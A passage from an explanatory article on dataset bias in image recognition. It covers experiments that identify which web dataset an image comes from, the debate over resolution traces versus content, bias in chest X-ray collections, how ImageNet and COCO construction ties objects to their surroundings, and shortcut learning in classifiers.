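| Chance | 33.3 |

The network beats chance on every form of the images, even a single colour. YFCC's images are darker on average than the others, and this alone makes many of them recognisable. Shuffling all the pixels keeps the colours but destroys every shape, and it lowers accuracy by 30 points. When Zeng and colleagues instead shuffled squares of 16 by 16 pixels, accuracy was almost as high as on intact images. The network therefore needs small local patterns but hardly any of the overall layout.

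The list of objects is the easiest form to interpret, because the classifier gives each object a weight for each dataset. Traffic lights, clock towers and telephone poles point to YFCC, while household goods and products such as vases, dolls and rings point to CC and DataComp. YFCC's images contain the largest number of different objects and DataComp's the smallest. Zeng and colleagues trace these differences to the way the datasets were collected. YFCC's images come from Flickr, where users upload landscapes and pictures of friends. DataComp's makers kept images that resemble those in ImageNet, which tend to show one object each, so DataComp may have inherited ImageNet's bias.

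They repeated the control with false datasets for bounding boxes and edge drawings, and accuracy on new images was again no better than chance. They conclude that the three datasets differ substantially in what they show and in the shapes and spatial arrangement of objects. They think low-level traces matter less, because the autoencoder, which should remove many of them, lowered accuracy by less than five points.

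### The case for image size

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the networks mostly recognise traces of the images' original resolution, which remain after resizing. Every image in these experiments is resized to 224 by 224 pixels, which Liu and He had thought would prevent the network from using the original size directly. But the software calculates each new pixel from several old ones, and the result depends on how much the size changed. For example, a thumbnail 100 pixels wide becomes blurry when it is enlarged, while a photograph 2,000 pixels wide has to be shrunk.

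The datasets differ in image size. DataComp dominates among images about 100 pixels across, and CC is the most common at around 640 pixels. YFCC's images fall within a narrow range of sizes. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three modern networks on 10,000 images per dataset, and the networks identified which dataset an image came from with 84% to 87% accuracy. Most of their mistakes were on images of sizes that several datasets share. That pattern would be expected if the networks used size, but size and content may be correlated. If small web images are often product pictures, for example, a network that used only content could make similar mistakes.

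Their best evidence comes from 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, which they generated and gave to the trained networks. ConvNeXt V2 assigned 808 of them to DataComp, and the other two networks assigned 746 and 831. When the textures measured 640 by 640 pixels, ConvNeXt V2 assigned only 226 to DataComp and 510 to CC, so it doesn't simply assign anything that doesn't look like a scene to DataComp. The original size clearly affects the classification when an image has no other cues. The textures can't show how much it affects the classification of a photograph of a street, which has many other cues.

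Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to weaken the resizing traces in real photographs. They shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 by 224, so that the last resizing step was the same for all of them. ConvNeXt V2's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 70.9%, and the other two networks lost 13 and 18 points. Part of this loss may be due to missing detail, since the shrinking also removes small objects, lettering and texture.

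A third experiment used only the detail that resizing destroys. Each image was shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels and returned to its original size, and the difference from the original was kept as a residual image. Networks trained on these residuals reached accuracies of 88 to 89%, higher than networks trained on the photographs. However, the lost detail lies mostly along edges, so a residual still shows the outlines of objects and letters, which Zeng and colleagues found to be informative in their own right. The procedure also exaggerates differences in image size. A 100-pixel thumbnail loses almost nothing when it is enlarged to 224 pixels and shrunk again, so its residual should be nearly blank, unlike any ordinary training image.

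### Sorting images without dataset labels

If a classifier will use any difference it can find, one way to look for differences in content alone is to avoid training it on dataset labels. Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, a network that learned from 142 million images without human labels. In training it had to give similar descriptions to differently cropped, resized and recoloured versions of the same picture, which should make its descriptions depend more on content than on resolution. They reduced each description to 20 numbers and grouped the images with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres among the data and assigns each image to the nearest one. With three datasets they asked for three groups, and then matched groups to datasets in whichever way gave the most correct answers:

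$$\mathrm{Acc}=\max_{\pi}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\bigl[c_i=\pi(\hat c_i)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the number of images, $c_i$ is the dataset image $i$ comes from, $\hat c_i$ is the group it was put in, and π is the matching.

The result was 46.95%, compared with 66.9% for a linear classifier trained with dataset labels on the same DINOv2 descriptions. Further training of DINOv2 itself raised the latter figure to 85.7%. Larger versions of DINOv2 did no better at grouping the web images, although they improved from 82% to 96% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten object classes. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that most of the apparent difference between the datasets disappears when only content is considered.

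But grouping finds the largest differences among the images, which may not be the differences between the datasets. Suppose one dataset shows sailing boats and poodles, and another shows rowing boats and terriers. If the images were divided into two groups, one would almost certainly be boats and the other dogs. Each group would contain equal numbers of images from each dataset, so the accuracy would be 50%, no better than chance, even though the content always identifies the dataset. Using four groups might solve the problem. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried up to ten groups for the web datasets and found that the groups matched the datasets no more closely, but ten is a small number for such varied collections.

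Another of their experiments has the same weakness. They used software to increase the resolution of DataComp images and tried to tell the new versions from the originals. Grouping scored 50.0%, the same as guessing, while a linear classifier on the same descriptions scored 76.6%. This supports their claim that grouping is insensitive to resolution. But grouping missed a difference that the descriptions contained, so it could also miss differences in content.

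The groups differ somewhat in content. Saleknia and Sabokrou looked at the correctly grouped images and found mostly people, clothes and interiors from CC, product pictures from DataComp, and outdoor scenes from YFCC. They used CLIP to compare each of these images with short descriptions of the three themes, and about 85% in each dataset matched the expected theme. These percentages are weak evidence about the datasets as a whole, because fewer than half of all the images were correctly grouped, and those would naturally be the ones that fit their group's theme.

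### Which explanation does the evidence support?

Saleknia and Sabokrou describe an image as a pair (*s*, *n*), in which *s* is its content and *n* is everything else, such as resolution and compression. A classifier trained on dataset labels can use both. The dispute is about how well one could do with *s* alone. If $p_i(s)$ is the distribution of content in dataset *i*, and the *K* datasets contribute equally many images, the best possible accuracy from content is

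$$A_S=\frac1K\int\max_i\,p_i(s)\,ds$$

We can't directly calculate $A_S$, the best possible accuracy from content alone. But the accuracy achieved using only information derived from the content gives a lower limit, because leaving out information can't raise the best possible accuracy. If captions depend only on content, the 66.1% that Zeng and colleagues got from paragraph captions means that $A_S$ is at least about 66%. The 47% from grouping is a weaker lower limit, so the two results are compatible.

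Captions are the best evidence that the datasets differ in content, because text has no traces of image resizing. Image size could affect the captions only through the captioning model, which might produce vaguer descriptions of blurry thumbnails. This is unlikely to explain most of the 33-point gain over chance, since the captions differ so plainly in subject. The images that Zeng and colleagues generated from one-sentence captions also suggest that content matters. A single model produced all of them, so they have no trace of the original images' sizes, yet a network still identified the dataset for 58.1% of them.

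Some of the other reduced forms are weaker evidence than they seem. Zeng and colleagues drew the outlines at each picture's stored size and then resized the drawings. A thin line would become more than twice as thick on a 100-pixel thumbnail and about half as thick on a 500-pixel photograph, so line thickness may reveal the original size. The autoencoder may also preserve the blur of an enlarged thumbnail, since it is designed to reproduce the picture it receives. Differences in resolution could therefore account for part of both the 73.2% and the 77.4%.

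Networks can use resolution as a cue, and the textures show that at least some do. Saleknia and Sabokrou's networks had only 10,000 training images per dataset, however, while those of Liu and He and of Zeng and colleagues had a million. Saleknia and Sabokrou probably got similar accuracy because their networks were already trained on ImageNet, but the networks may still use different cues. Liu and He lost only six points when they reduced images to 64 by 64 pixels, while Saleknia and Sabokrou lost 13 to 18 at 112 by 112. The procedures differ in other ways, but this suggests that a network with a million examples per dataset depends less on fine traces.

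The two sides also disagree about why more training images help. Liu and He see it as a sign that the network learns patterns in the content. According to Saleknia and Sabokrou, a larger sample lets the network learn more accurately how sizes are distributed in each dataset. But they also show that 2,000 images from CC are enough to reproduce its distribution of sizes almost perfectly, while Liu and He's accuracy still rose from 80.1% with 100,000 images per dataset to 84.7% with a million. The extra images would therefore not be needed to learn which sizes are common, though they could still help the network detect traces of resizing more accurately.

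So content alone can identify the dataset for about two-thirds of the images or more, and traces of resolution provide a second cue of unknown importance. Subtracting 66 from 82 doesn't give the second cue's share, because the cues overlap. In one comparison by Zeng and colleagues, a network scored 61.5% when given object boxes, 73.1% when given outlines, and 73.1% when given both. A more direct test, which none of the three studies ran, would be to retrain the classifier on images selected so that their original sizes match across datasets. As of October 2026, neither Liu and He nor Zeng and colleagues appear to have published a reply.

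### Camera and compression traces in visual encoders

Networks can retain traces of how an image was processed even when nobody trains them to identify datasets. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They changed the compression, sharpness or size of ImageNet photographs, often invisibly, and trained a linear classifier to recover the alteration from the encoder's output. With the best vision-language encoders, the classifier was more than 80% accurate on each alteration, choosing among six levels of compression, three of sharpening and three of resizing.

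Images also retain traces of the camera that took them. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with records of the camera and its settings, then covered the central 95% of each picture to hide what it showed. From the remaining border, a classifier identified which of nine manufacturers made the camera more than 20% of the time with any of the vision-language encoders, and more than 30% with some encoders, compared with 11% by chance.

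These results make Saleknia and Sabokrou's mechanism more plausible, since encoders trained for other purposes also retain information about resizing. They also support the choice of DINOv2, because self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels, generally retained the least information about processing. Ramos and colleagues suspected that heavy cropping and recolouring of the training images caused this. They trained a vision-language encoder with and without these changes, and it retained less information about processing when trained with them.

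### Chest X-rays

Chest X-rays all show the same part of the body in the same pose, so datasets of them can't differ in subject the way YFCC and DataComp do. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, used four large public collections: NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR from the United States, and PadChest from Spain. They took 100,000 frontal images from each, saved them as JPEG files with the same compression and size, and put no patient in both the training and test sets. They also cropped the images to the lungs and covered the two upper corners, where hospitals' markings usually appear.

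ResNet50, a standard network, still identified the collection almost every time, with an average F1 score of 99.3. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum here is 100. The network scored 99.0 when everything except the heart, lungs and adjacent vessels was blacked out, 86.6 on maps of the organs, and 88.6 on their outlines. When Dack and Dai shuffled all the pixels in the cropped images, the score fell to 62.5, still far above what guessing among four collections would give.

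A score of 88.6 from outlines alone is hard to reconcile with Dack and Dai's view that the bias comes from brightness and texture and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant. They found that each lung fills about 16 to 17% of a PadChest image on average, compared with 12 to 14% in the other collections, but this difference could come from framing as easily as from anatomy. Fine texture can't be essential, because the network scored 93.7 on images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Since the collections' images came in different sizes, resizing may have left traces here too, which converting the files to one format would not remove.

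The bias could affect diagnosis, though the study did not test this. Suppose a team trains a model on X-rays from two hospitals, and 30% of the patients at one have pneumonia but only 5% at the other. A model that recognises the hospital can improve its score without looking for pneumonia. The features that identify the hospital would then be a spurious cue, and the model would do worse at a third hospital, or at the same two if the proportion of patients with pneumonia changed.

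### Does telling datasets apart predict failure?

A network can tell two datasets apart almost perfectly even when they show the same objects. When Saleknia and Sabokrou increased the resolution of DataComp images without changing the objects in them, a fully trained network distinguished the new versions from the originals with 95.4% accuracy. An object classifier might do equally well on both versions. The difference would harm it only by giving it a spurious cue, which dataset classification accuracy doesn't measure. Classifiers trained on ImageNet do lose accuracy on ImageNetV2, but we can't identify which difference causes the loss from the fact that a network tells the two datasets apart with 81.8% accuracy.

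Ramos and colleagues studied this connection directly. They labelled each test image by a vote among the training images that an encoder described most similarly, and varied the compression of the training images. Suppose the test image shows a boat. In one version, the training images of boats had the same compression as the test image and all the others had a different one, which made the boats easier to find. In another version, the boats differed from the test image in compression and all the others matched it. The matching compression then drew the vote towards the wrong classes, and accuracy fell considerably for some encoders, especially vision-language ones. When compression varied at random across the training set, accuracy was only slightly lower than when all the images had the same compression. The encoders were equally able to register compression in every version, but this ability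 did serious harm only when compression was tied to the wrong label.

Ramos and colleagues call these arrangements extreme, but they found a similar effect in unaltered photographs. They photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used the encoders to find each photograph's partner. When all the photographs except the partner came from the same type of camera as the search photograph, the encoders often picked one of those instead. One encoder's success rate fell from nearly perfect to below 85%.

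The web datasets share no object labels, so Liu and He measured cross-dataset generalization with a substitute task. They trained a network on each dataset to recognise two altered versions of the same image among many other images, then measured each network's error, called the loss, on all six datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on YFCC | CC | DataComp | WIT | LAION | ImageNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
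| YFCC | 1.76 | 2.20 | 2.67 | 2.08 | 2.76 | 2.03 | 2.25 |
| CC | 1.97 | 1.76 | 1.89 | 2.01 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 1.91 |
| DataComp | 2.22 | 1.89 | 1.77 | 2.16 | 1.80 | 2.02 | 1.98 |
| WIT | 1.97 | 2.06 | 2.24 | 1.74 | 2.29 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| LAION | 2.33 | 1.90 | 1.79 | 2.24 | 1.78 | 2.10 | 2.02 |
| ImageNet | 1.94 | 2.08 | 2.04 | 2.16 | 2.23 | 1.74 | 2.03 |
| All six combined | 1.94 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.85 | 1.86 | 1.87 |

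In every column, the network trained on that column's dataset has the lowest loss, but the size of the gap varies greatly. DataComp and LAION, the pair hardest to tell apart, are almost interchangeable. On LAION, a network trained on DataComp has a loss of 1.80, compared with 1.78 for the one trained on LAION itself and 2.76 for the one trained on YFCC. The gaps also depend on the task. When the networks had to fill in missing parts of images instead, the loss on YFCC ranged only from 0.419 to 0.429 across the six training sets.

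This is better evidence of practical harm than dataset classification, but neither task involves naming objects, and the losses could reflect differences in resolution as well as content. The network in the last row of the table was trained on a sixth of the images from each dataset, to keep the total number the same. It has the best mean, 1.87, but does worse on each dataset than the network trained on that dataset alone.

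## How does building a benchmark tie objects to their surroundings?

Boats spend much of their time in boatyards, in sheds and on trailers, but few photos of them there reach a benchmark. A photo gets in only if someone takes it, a search engine returns it, and annotators, who check or write the labels, accept it. If photos of boats on water pass any of these steps more easily than photos of boats on land, that step increases the share of boat photos that show water.

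The effects multiply. For each step *k*, let $r_k$ be the share of boats on water that get through, divided by the share of boats on land that do. Then

$$\text{odds}(\text{water}\mid\text{boat, dataset})=\text{odds}(\text{water}\mid\text{boat, world})\times r_1\times r_2\times\dots\times r_K$$

Suppose boats are on land half the time, so the odds of water to land start at 1 to 1. People are four times as likely to photograph a boat if it is on water, and a search engine is twice as likely to return a photo of a boat on water as one of a boat on land. Annotators accept 95% of the boats on water and 76% of those on land, a ratio of 1.25. The odds become 4 × 2 × 1.25, or 10 to 1, so 91% of the boats in the dataset are on water, although nobody set out to favor water. These numbers are invented, but the ImageNet and COCO papers describe their procedures in enough detail to show where real preferences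 can enter.

### Choosing the classes

ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a dictionary that groups synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy. Russakovsky and colleagues report that for the first competition, in 2010, the organisers drew concepts at random and removed the obscure ones. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, and the list now has 120 breeds. No class may be above another in the hierarchy, so the list can't contain both "dog" and "whippet". This rule stops classes from overlapping in meaning, but objects from different classes still often occur together in the real world, as Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*.

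The list of classes also determines which surroundings are informative. If "boat" is the only class that floats, water is enough to identify it. If the list has several kinds of ship, water narrows the choice, but a model still needs features of the ship itself. A lawn may help to tell a whippet from a toaster, but it helps much less with telling one from a terrier.

COCO has 91 object classes that a four-year-old should recognise. Lin and colleagues gathered 272 candidates, partly by asking children aged four to eight to name everything they saw, and then voted on them. They dropped classes for which 5,000 examples would be hard to find. They also left out "stuff", which includes background materials such as water, so COCO's original labels can't be used to measure how often its boats appear on water.

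### Searching for pictures

ImageNet's makers looked for pictures of whippets by searching for "whippet", "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and repeated their searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. A poster from the project, ImageNet (2009), lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr as sources and gives an average of more than 10,000 candidate images per concept. The finished dataset has about 650 per concept, so they kept roughly one candidate in fifteen.

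A search for a single object tends to return what Lin and colleagues call iconic images. The top results for "bike", for example, show a bike from the side, unobstructed and near the centre of an uncluttered photograph. Such pictures can underrepresent unusual settings, but they leave less room for context. In ImageNet's localisation images, an object fills 35.8% of the picture on average, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, a 2025 audit of ImageNet's validation images, found many whose bounding box covers almost the whole picture. It concentrated on the others because they give a model more surroundings to rely on.

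The COCO team wanted images of objects in everyday scenes, so they searched Flickr for pairs of objects, such as "dog + car", and for objects together with one of 40 scene types, chosen because the objects often appear in them. Workers then looked through grids of 128 candidates and removed the iconic images. Only 10% of COCO's images show a single class of object, compared with over 60% in PASCAL VOC and ImageNet's detection set. Searching for combinations gives COCO more varied viewpoints, but it also makes it rarer for an object to appear without the things usually found around it. This was deliberate, since the dataset was meant to encourage research on context.

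Training on COCO's richer scenes gave better results than training on PASCAL VOC when the test images came from COCO, but worse results when they came from PASCAL. Lin and colleagues trained the same detector on each dataset and compared the two versions on PASCAL's 20 classes. On PASCAL's images, the PASCAL-trained detector had an mAP of 29.6 and the COCO-trained detector 26.8. On COCO's images, the PASCAL-trained detector scored 16.9 and the COCO-trained detector 19.1. They suggest that difficult images may act as noise for a detector too simple to learn from them, so a stronger detector might have benefited more.

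### A tag in the corner of the horse pictures

Photographers favour certain places and occasions, and their pictures may carry other marks of their source. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues describe an extreme case they found in PASCAL VOC. About a fifth of the horse pictures, in both the training and test sets, had a copyright tag near the bottom edge. These pictures came from a website devoted to horses. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tag.

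Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered it by examining a classifier built on Fisher vectors, which summarise the small local patterns in an image. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that works backwards through a model and divides its score *f(x)* among the pixels, so that the shares $R_p$ add up to the score:

$$\sum_p R_p=f(x)$$

A map of these shares shows which parts of the picture raised or lowered the score. In many horse pictures, the largest contributions came from the tag. The classifier no longer detected a horse when Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from a horse picture, and it did detect one when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow.

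The classifier's AP for horses was 80.45, almost the same as the 81.60 of a neural network whose decisions hardly changed when the tag was removed. Over all 20 classes, the network was much better, with an mAP of 72.1 against 60.0. The tag probably helped the older classifier score nearly as well as the network on horses, but the edited pictures are only examples, so we can't tell from them how much of its score depended on the tag. Most horse pictures have no tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the maps by similarity, they found that the classifier also used horses with riders, as well as hurdles and other surroundings of riding competitions, where many of the pictures were taken.

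They attribute the network's resistance mainly to its earlier training on ImageNet, which has related classes such as zebras and sorrel horses. But the network was also trained on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, while the Fisher vector classifier was trained on the 2007 edition, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ImageNet.

The network accepted only square inputs, so the researchers extended each picture by repeating the pixels along its border. For aeroplanes, this usually added a plain blue strip of sky, which the network had learned to associate with the class. Changing the padding method strongly affected its predictions. Preprocessing images after they are collected can therefore make part of the background easier for a model to use as a cue.

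### What annotators can and cannot correct

ImageNet's annotators worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They read the definition of a class, looked at a grid of pictures and selected every one that showed an object of that class, even if the scene was cluttered or the object was partly hidden. At least ten people voted on a first batch for each class, and the organisers used their level of agreement to decide how many votes the remaining pictures needed, which was more for "Burmese cat" than for "cat".

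Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 of the competition's test images and found five labeling errors, an accuracy of 99.7%. But when Tsipras and colleagues asked annotators the same kind of question about other possible labels, the annotators accepted another label at least as often as the ImageNet label for nearly 40% of the images.

ImageNet's original annotators judged one proposed label without seeing the other classes. A picture can contain several objects, or a dog that looks like two different breeds, and someone who sees a terrier labeled as a similar breed may easily accept it. The label therefore depends heavily on the search term used to find the image. When Tsipras and colleagues showed annotators several plausible labels together, the annotators selected far fewer, but their choice of main object matched ImageNet's label for only about 80% of the images.

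Annotators also have little control over context in this procedure. They can reject a picture without a boat, but they can't add pictures of boats on trailers that the search engine didn't return. They may strengthen the link between boats and water if they accept a blurred white shape at sea and reject the same shape in a yard. Tsipras and colleagues did not test this.

### One label for several objects

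Each image in ImageNet's classification task has one label, even if it shows objects from several classes. Labelling every class would have been expensive. The separate detection task had 200 classes and 60,000 validation and test images, so asking about every class in every image would have taken 12 million questions. That is 80 times as many as giving 150,000 images one label each. The organisers reduced the work by asking first about broad groups, such as animals.

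Tsipras and colleagues measured how often ImageNet's single label leaves out other objects in an image. They took 10,000 validation images, ten from each class, and collected the top five predictions from each of ten models for every image. Annotators removed implausible labels, and a second group chose one label for each distinct object and one for the main object. They found objects from at least two classes in 2,156 images. In 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object that differed from ImageNet's label. The true number of images with several objects may be higher, because annotators could not choose an object that none of the models had predicted, unless it was ImageNet's label.

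ImageNet, for example, has separate classes for "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, and "military uniform". Pictures labeled "pickelhaube" often show a soldier whose uniform is more prominent than the helmet. Training treats "military uniform" as a wrong answer for these pictures, although the uniform is there. A model can do well by learning that pictures with both usually have the helmet's label, and it then treats a uniform as evidence for a helmet.

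Models often predicted the ImageNet label even for the 650 images where annotators preferred a different main object, and much more often than if they had picked at random among the objects in the image. Tsipras and colleagues see this as evidence that models exploit regularities specific to ImageNet. But a model could recognise both objects and have learned which one is usually the label in ImageNet, so the result doesn't prove that models ignore the object annotators preferred.

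Giving each image a single label also distorts the score. Accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower on images with several objects, but nearly all of this gap disappeared when Tsipras and colleagues counted the name of any object in the picture as correct. The competition's usual rule, which gives a model five guesses, also reduces the problem, but it doesn't change the labels used in training.

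### Counting companions in COCO

Eight annotators looked for all 91 COCO classes in each image, and a class went on to the next stage if any of them marked it. Researchers can use these labels to count how often objects appear together.

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, found that classifiers often rely on such companions. To describe the dataset itself, Shetty and colleagues use the co-occurrence ratio, the share of images with object *A* that also contain object *B*:

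$$NC(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{Count}(A\cap B)}{\mathrm{Count}(A)}$$

At least 90% of images containing a skateboard also contain a person, and the same is true for surfboards, tennis rackets and handbags. Many other classes appear with one particular class in more than 60% of their images.

The ratio depends on which object you start from. Suppose a dataset has 40,000 images, with people in 20,000, skateboards in 1,000, and both in 900. Then 90% of the images with skateboards also have people, but only 4.5% of the images with people also have skateboards. A person is therefore weak evidence of a skateboard, but the absence of people is good evidence against one, since only 100 of the other 20,000 images (0.5%) have a skateboard. A classifier that lowers its skateboard score when an image has no people will usually be right on this dataset, but it may miss a skateboard leaning against a wall. For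 computer mice, keyboards and monitors, the ratios are similar in both directions, so each object is evidence of the others.

A high ratio can be misleading if the companion is common throughout the dataset. If 90% of all images showed people, a ratio of 90% for skateboards would mean no tie. Dividing the ratio by the companion's share of the whole dataset corrects for this. In the example, where the companion appears in half of all images, the result is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

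The ratio also cannot separate bias in the dataset from patterns in the world. People do ride skateboards, and they mostly carry their handbags. To measure how much COCO exaggerates the association with people, we would need to know how often these objects appear alone in the places where a model will be used.

### Missing negatives

Benchmark makers often discard the pictures that could weaken the tie between an object and its surroundings. If a search for boats returns an empty harbour, annotators correctly reject it, and the classification dataset loses a useful negative example. Another ImageNet class might supply some pictures of empty water, but the procedure doesn't ensure it.

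For the 2014 detection task, ImageNet's organisers reused images that annotators had rejected for some class. These made up 24% of the training set, and people checked them again for the target objects. Another 13% came from searches for whole scenes.

COCO's broader labels help separate objects from their surroundings. A beach picture with people but no surfboard counts as a negative example for surfboards, even if it came from a search for dogs. But every COCO search named at least one object, so an empty beach was unlikely to be included.

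### Why the test set and a larger sample keep the tie

ImageNet's organisers used the same kind of search and voting to collect the new validation and test images, which they divided at random, so any preference in these steps affects the training, validation and test sets. In PASCAL VOC, a similar overlap hid the classifier's reliance on the horse tag. The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horses in both halves of the dataset, so relying on it raised the test score. If the organisers had kept all the pictures from that website in the training set, the classifier would have had to recognise the test horses without the tag.

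When building COCO, Lin and colleagues downloaded at most five pictures that one photographer had taken within a short time, removed near-duplicates across the splits, and grouped images by photographer and date. This prevents a model from scoring well by memorising photographs that one person took on the same day. But skateboards still appear with people, because thousands of photographers independently photograph them together.

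*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that error rates in the ImageNet competition fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and examines when such gains are evidence of better image classification in general. Part of such a gain could come from models making better use of an object's surroundings.

Collecting more images in the same way doesn't solve this. If a source shows a person with a skateboard in a proportion *p* of its skateboard pictures, a random sample of *n* of them will have about the same proportion, with a standard error of

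$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 90% of a source's skateboard pictures include a person (*p* = 0.9), the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 pictures and 0.3 with 10,000. The larger sample estimates the source's proportion more precisely, but doesn't bring it closer to the proportion in the world. It does contain about 1,000 skateboards without people instead of 10, which may help a model learn what a skateboard looks like, although pictures with people still outnumber them nine to one.

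### Image-text pairs from the web

Collections of image-text pairs skip several steps of this process. They have no fixed list of classes, and nobody asks annotators whether each picture contains a boat. The text found with the picture replaces the label. Text such as "evening in the harbour" gives a model words for the surroundings that an ImageNet label would leave out, but it may not mention the boats. Photographers' preferences also still influence what the pictures show.

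Unchecked labels can be unreliable. In a smaller experiment, *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) used keyword searches on Flickr to collect 1.45 million images for 100 ImageNet classes, about eleven times as many as ImageNet has for those classes. In manual checks, only 10% to 50% of the labels were correct, depending on the class and the keywords. Such errors can be systematic. A photograph taken from a boat's deck may have the keyword "boat" but show only sea, which strengthens the tie between the word and the water.

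Makers of web datasets often use another model to remove images that match their text poorly. As Liu and He noted, both DataComp and LAION kept image-text pairs that CLIP had scored highly. If CLIP scores a boat on water higher than a boat in a shed, the filter makes water more likely to appear with boats in the dataset, just as a human annotator's preference would. A billion pairs may cover far more unusual settings than a million labelled photographs, but the argument about sample size still applies to biases from the web and the filter.

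These ties are also harder to count without class labels, and even COCO's labels would not have revealed a copyright tag. *ConceptScope* (2025) therefore looks for visual concepts in the images themselves. One of its tests uses training sets in which 75%, 90% or 95% of the images in each class have a matching background, so the researchers know which tie the method should find. In an ordinary web collection, nobody knows the ties in advance, and people still have to judge whether a concept the method finds belongs to the object or only tends to appear with it.

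## Why do classifiers learn the context, and when is that a mistake?

Training lowers a classifier's average error on its training images, and any cue that predicts the label helps with that. The procedure has no way to tell which pixels belong to the object. For a neural network with two classes, such as cows and camels, the usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\bigl(1+e^{-y_i f(x_i)}\bigr)$$

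Here *f(x)* is the network's score for an image, and *y* is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. An image adds almost nothing to the loss *L* if its score is large and has the right sign, and a lot if the sign is wrong. Gradient descent trains the network by changing its weights in small steps that reduce *L*. If grass predicts cows, a positive weight on grass reduces *L*.

### Cows, camels and average error

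Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cows and camels. The background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 95% of the images. The animal's shape gives the right answer in only 90%, because some animals are far away or half hidden. The errors from the two cues are independent.

The strength of a cue that is right with probability *p* is its log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 2.94 for the background and 2.20 for the shape. Because the cues are independent within each class, the best classifier adds their log-odds, counting evidence for a cow as positive and evidence for a camel as negative. A cow-shaped animal on sand scores 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, so the classifier labels it a camel.

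Following the background when the cues disagree is the right policy on this dataset, because the background is right in about two-thirds of those images, which make up 14% of the total. The shape affects how confident the classifier is but never changes its answer. The classifier therefore scores 95% on the benchmark, 50% if the backgrounds are random, and 0% if every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass. A classifier that uses only shape scores 90% in all three cases, so it would rank lower on the benchmark.

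If the background matched in only 80% of the images, its log-odds would be 1.39, and the best classifier would follow the shape. But weak cues can add up. If the sky also matched the animal in 80% of the images, independently of the ground, then whenever the sky and ground agreed, their combined log-odds would be 2.77, and the best classifier would follow them over the shape.

### Shortcut opportunities and least effort

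Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two causes. The first is a correlation in the data that makes a shortcut possible, such as the one between cows and grass. The second is the way a classifier combines features. A classifier only has to tell the classes apart, so it can rely on any feature that is sufficient for this and ignore the other features that make something a cow.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the positions changed, so it had learned the positions rather than the shapes, which people would have used.

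When several rules would suffice, the one a network learns depends on its architecture, training data, loss and optimisation method. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, could not have used position in this way. Geirhos and colleagues compare the preference for easy rules to the "Principle of Least Effort" in linguistics, by which speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". The comparison does not explain what makes a rule easy for a network.

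That question matters most when the shape is a perfect cue. Its log-odds are then infinite, and the best classifier can ignore the background. Networks often use the background anyway, and researchers have proposed several mechanisms for this.

### Simplicity bias

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue that networks rely on the simplest predictive cue and ignore more complex ones. They call a cue simpler if a classifier using only that cue would need fewer straight pieces in its decision boundary. One piece is enough when one class has low values and the other has high values, but the boundary needs four when the classes alternate in five bands.

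Shah and colleagues trained networks on artificial datasets that contained both simple and banded cues. They then shuffled one cue at a time across the test examples, so that it no longer predicted the label. When a dataset had one simple cue and 249 banded ones, all perfectly predictive, shuffling the simple cue reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded cues made no difference. The networks could learn banded cues, and did so when the researchers removed the simple one.

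The same happened with images. Each image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

In another test, the simple cue was right only 95% of the time, while each banded cue was right 100% of the time. Small networks still relied on the simple cue alone and scored about 95% on the test set, even after a search for better training settings. Average error can't explain this result, because a classifier that used a banded cue would have made fewer errors.

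For real photographs, the argument also assumes that spurious cues are simpler than the object's features. Shah and colleagues present this as a hypothesis but did not measure it. It is plausible for grass, which a network could detect from colour alone. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They define the bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

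### Gradient starvation

Another explanation concerns what happens after a network has learned its first useful cue. In gradient descent, each image pulls on the weights in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y f(x)}}$$

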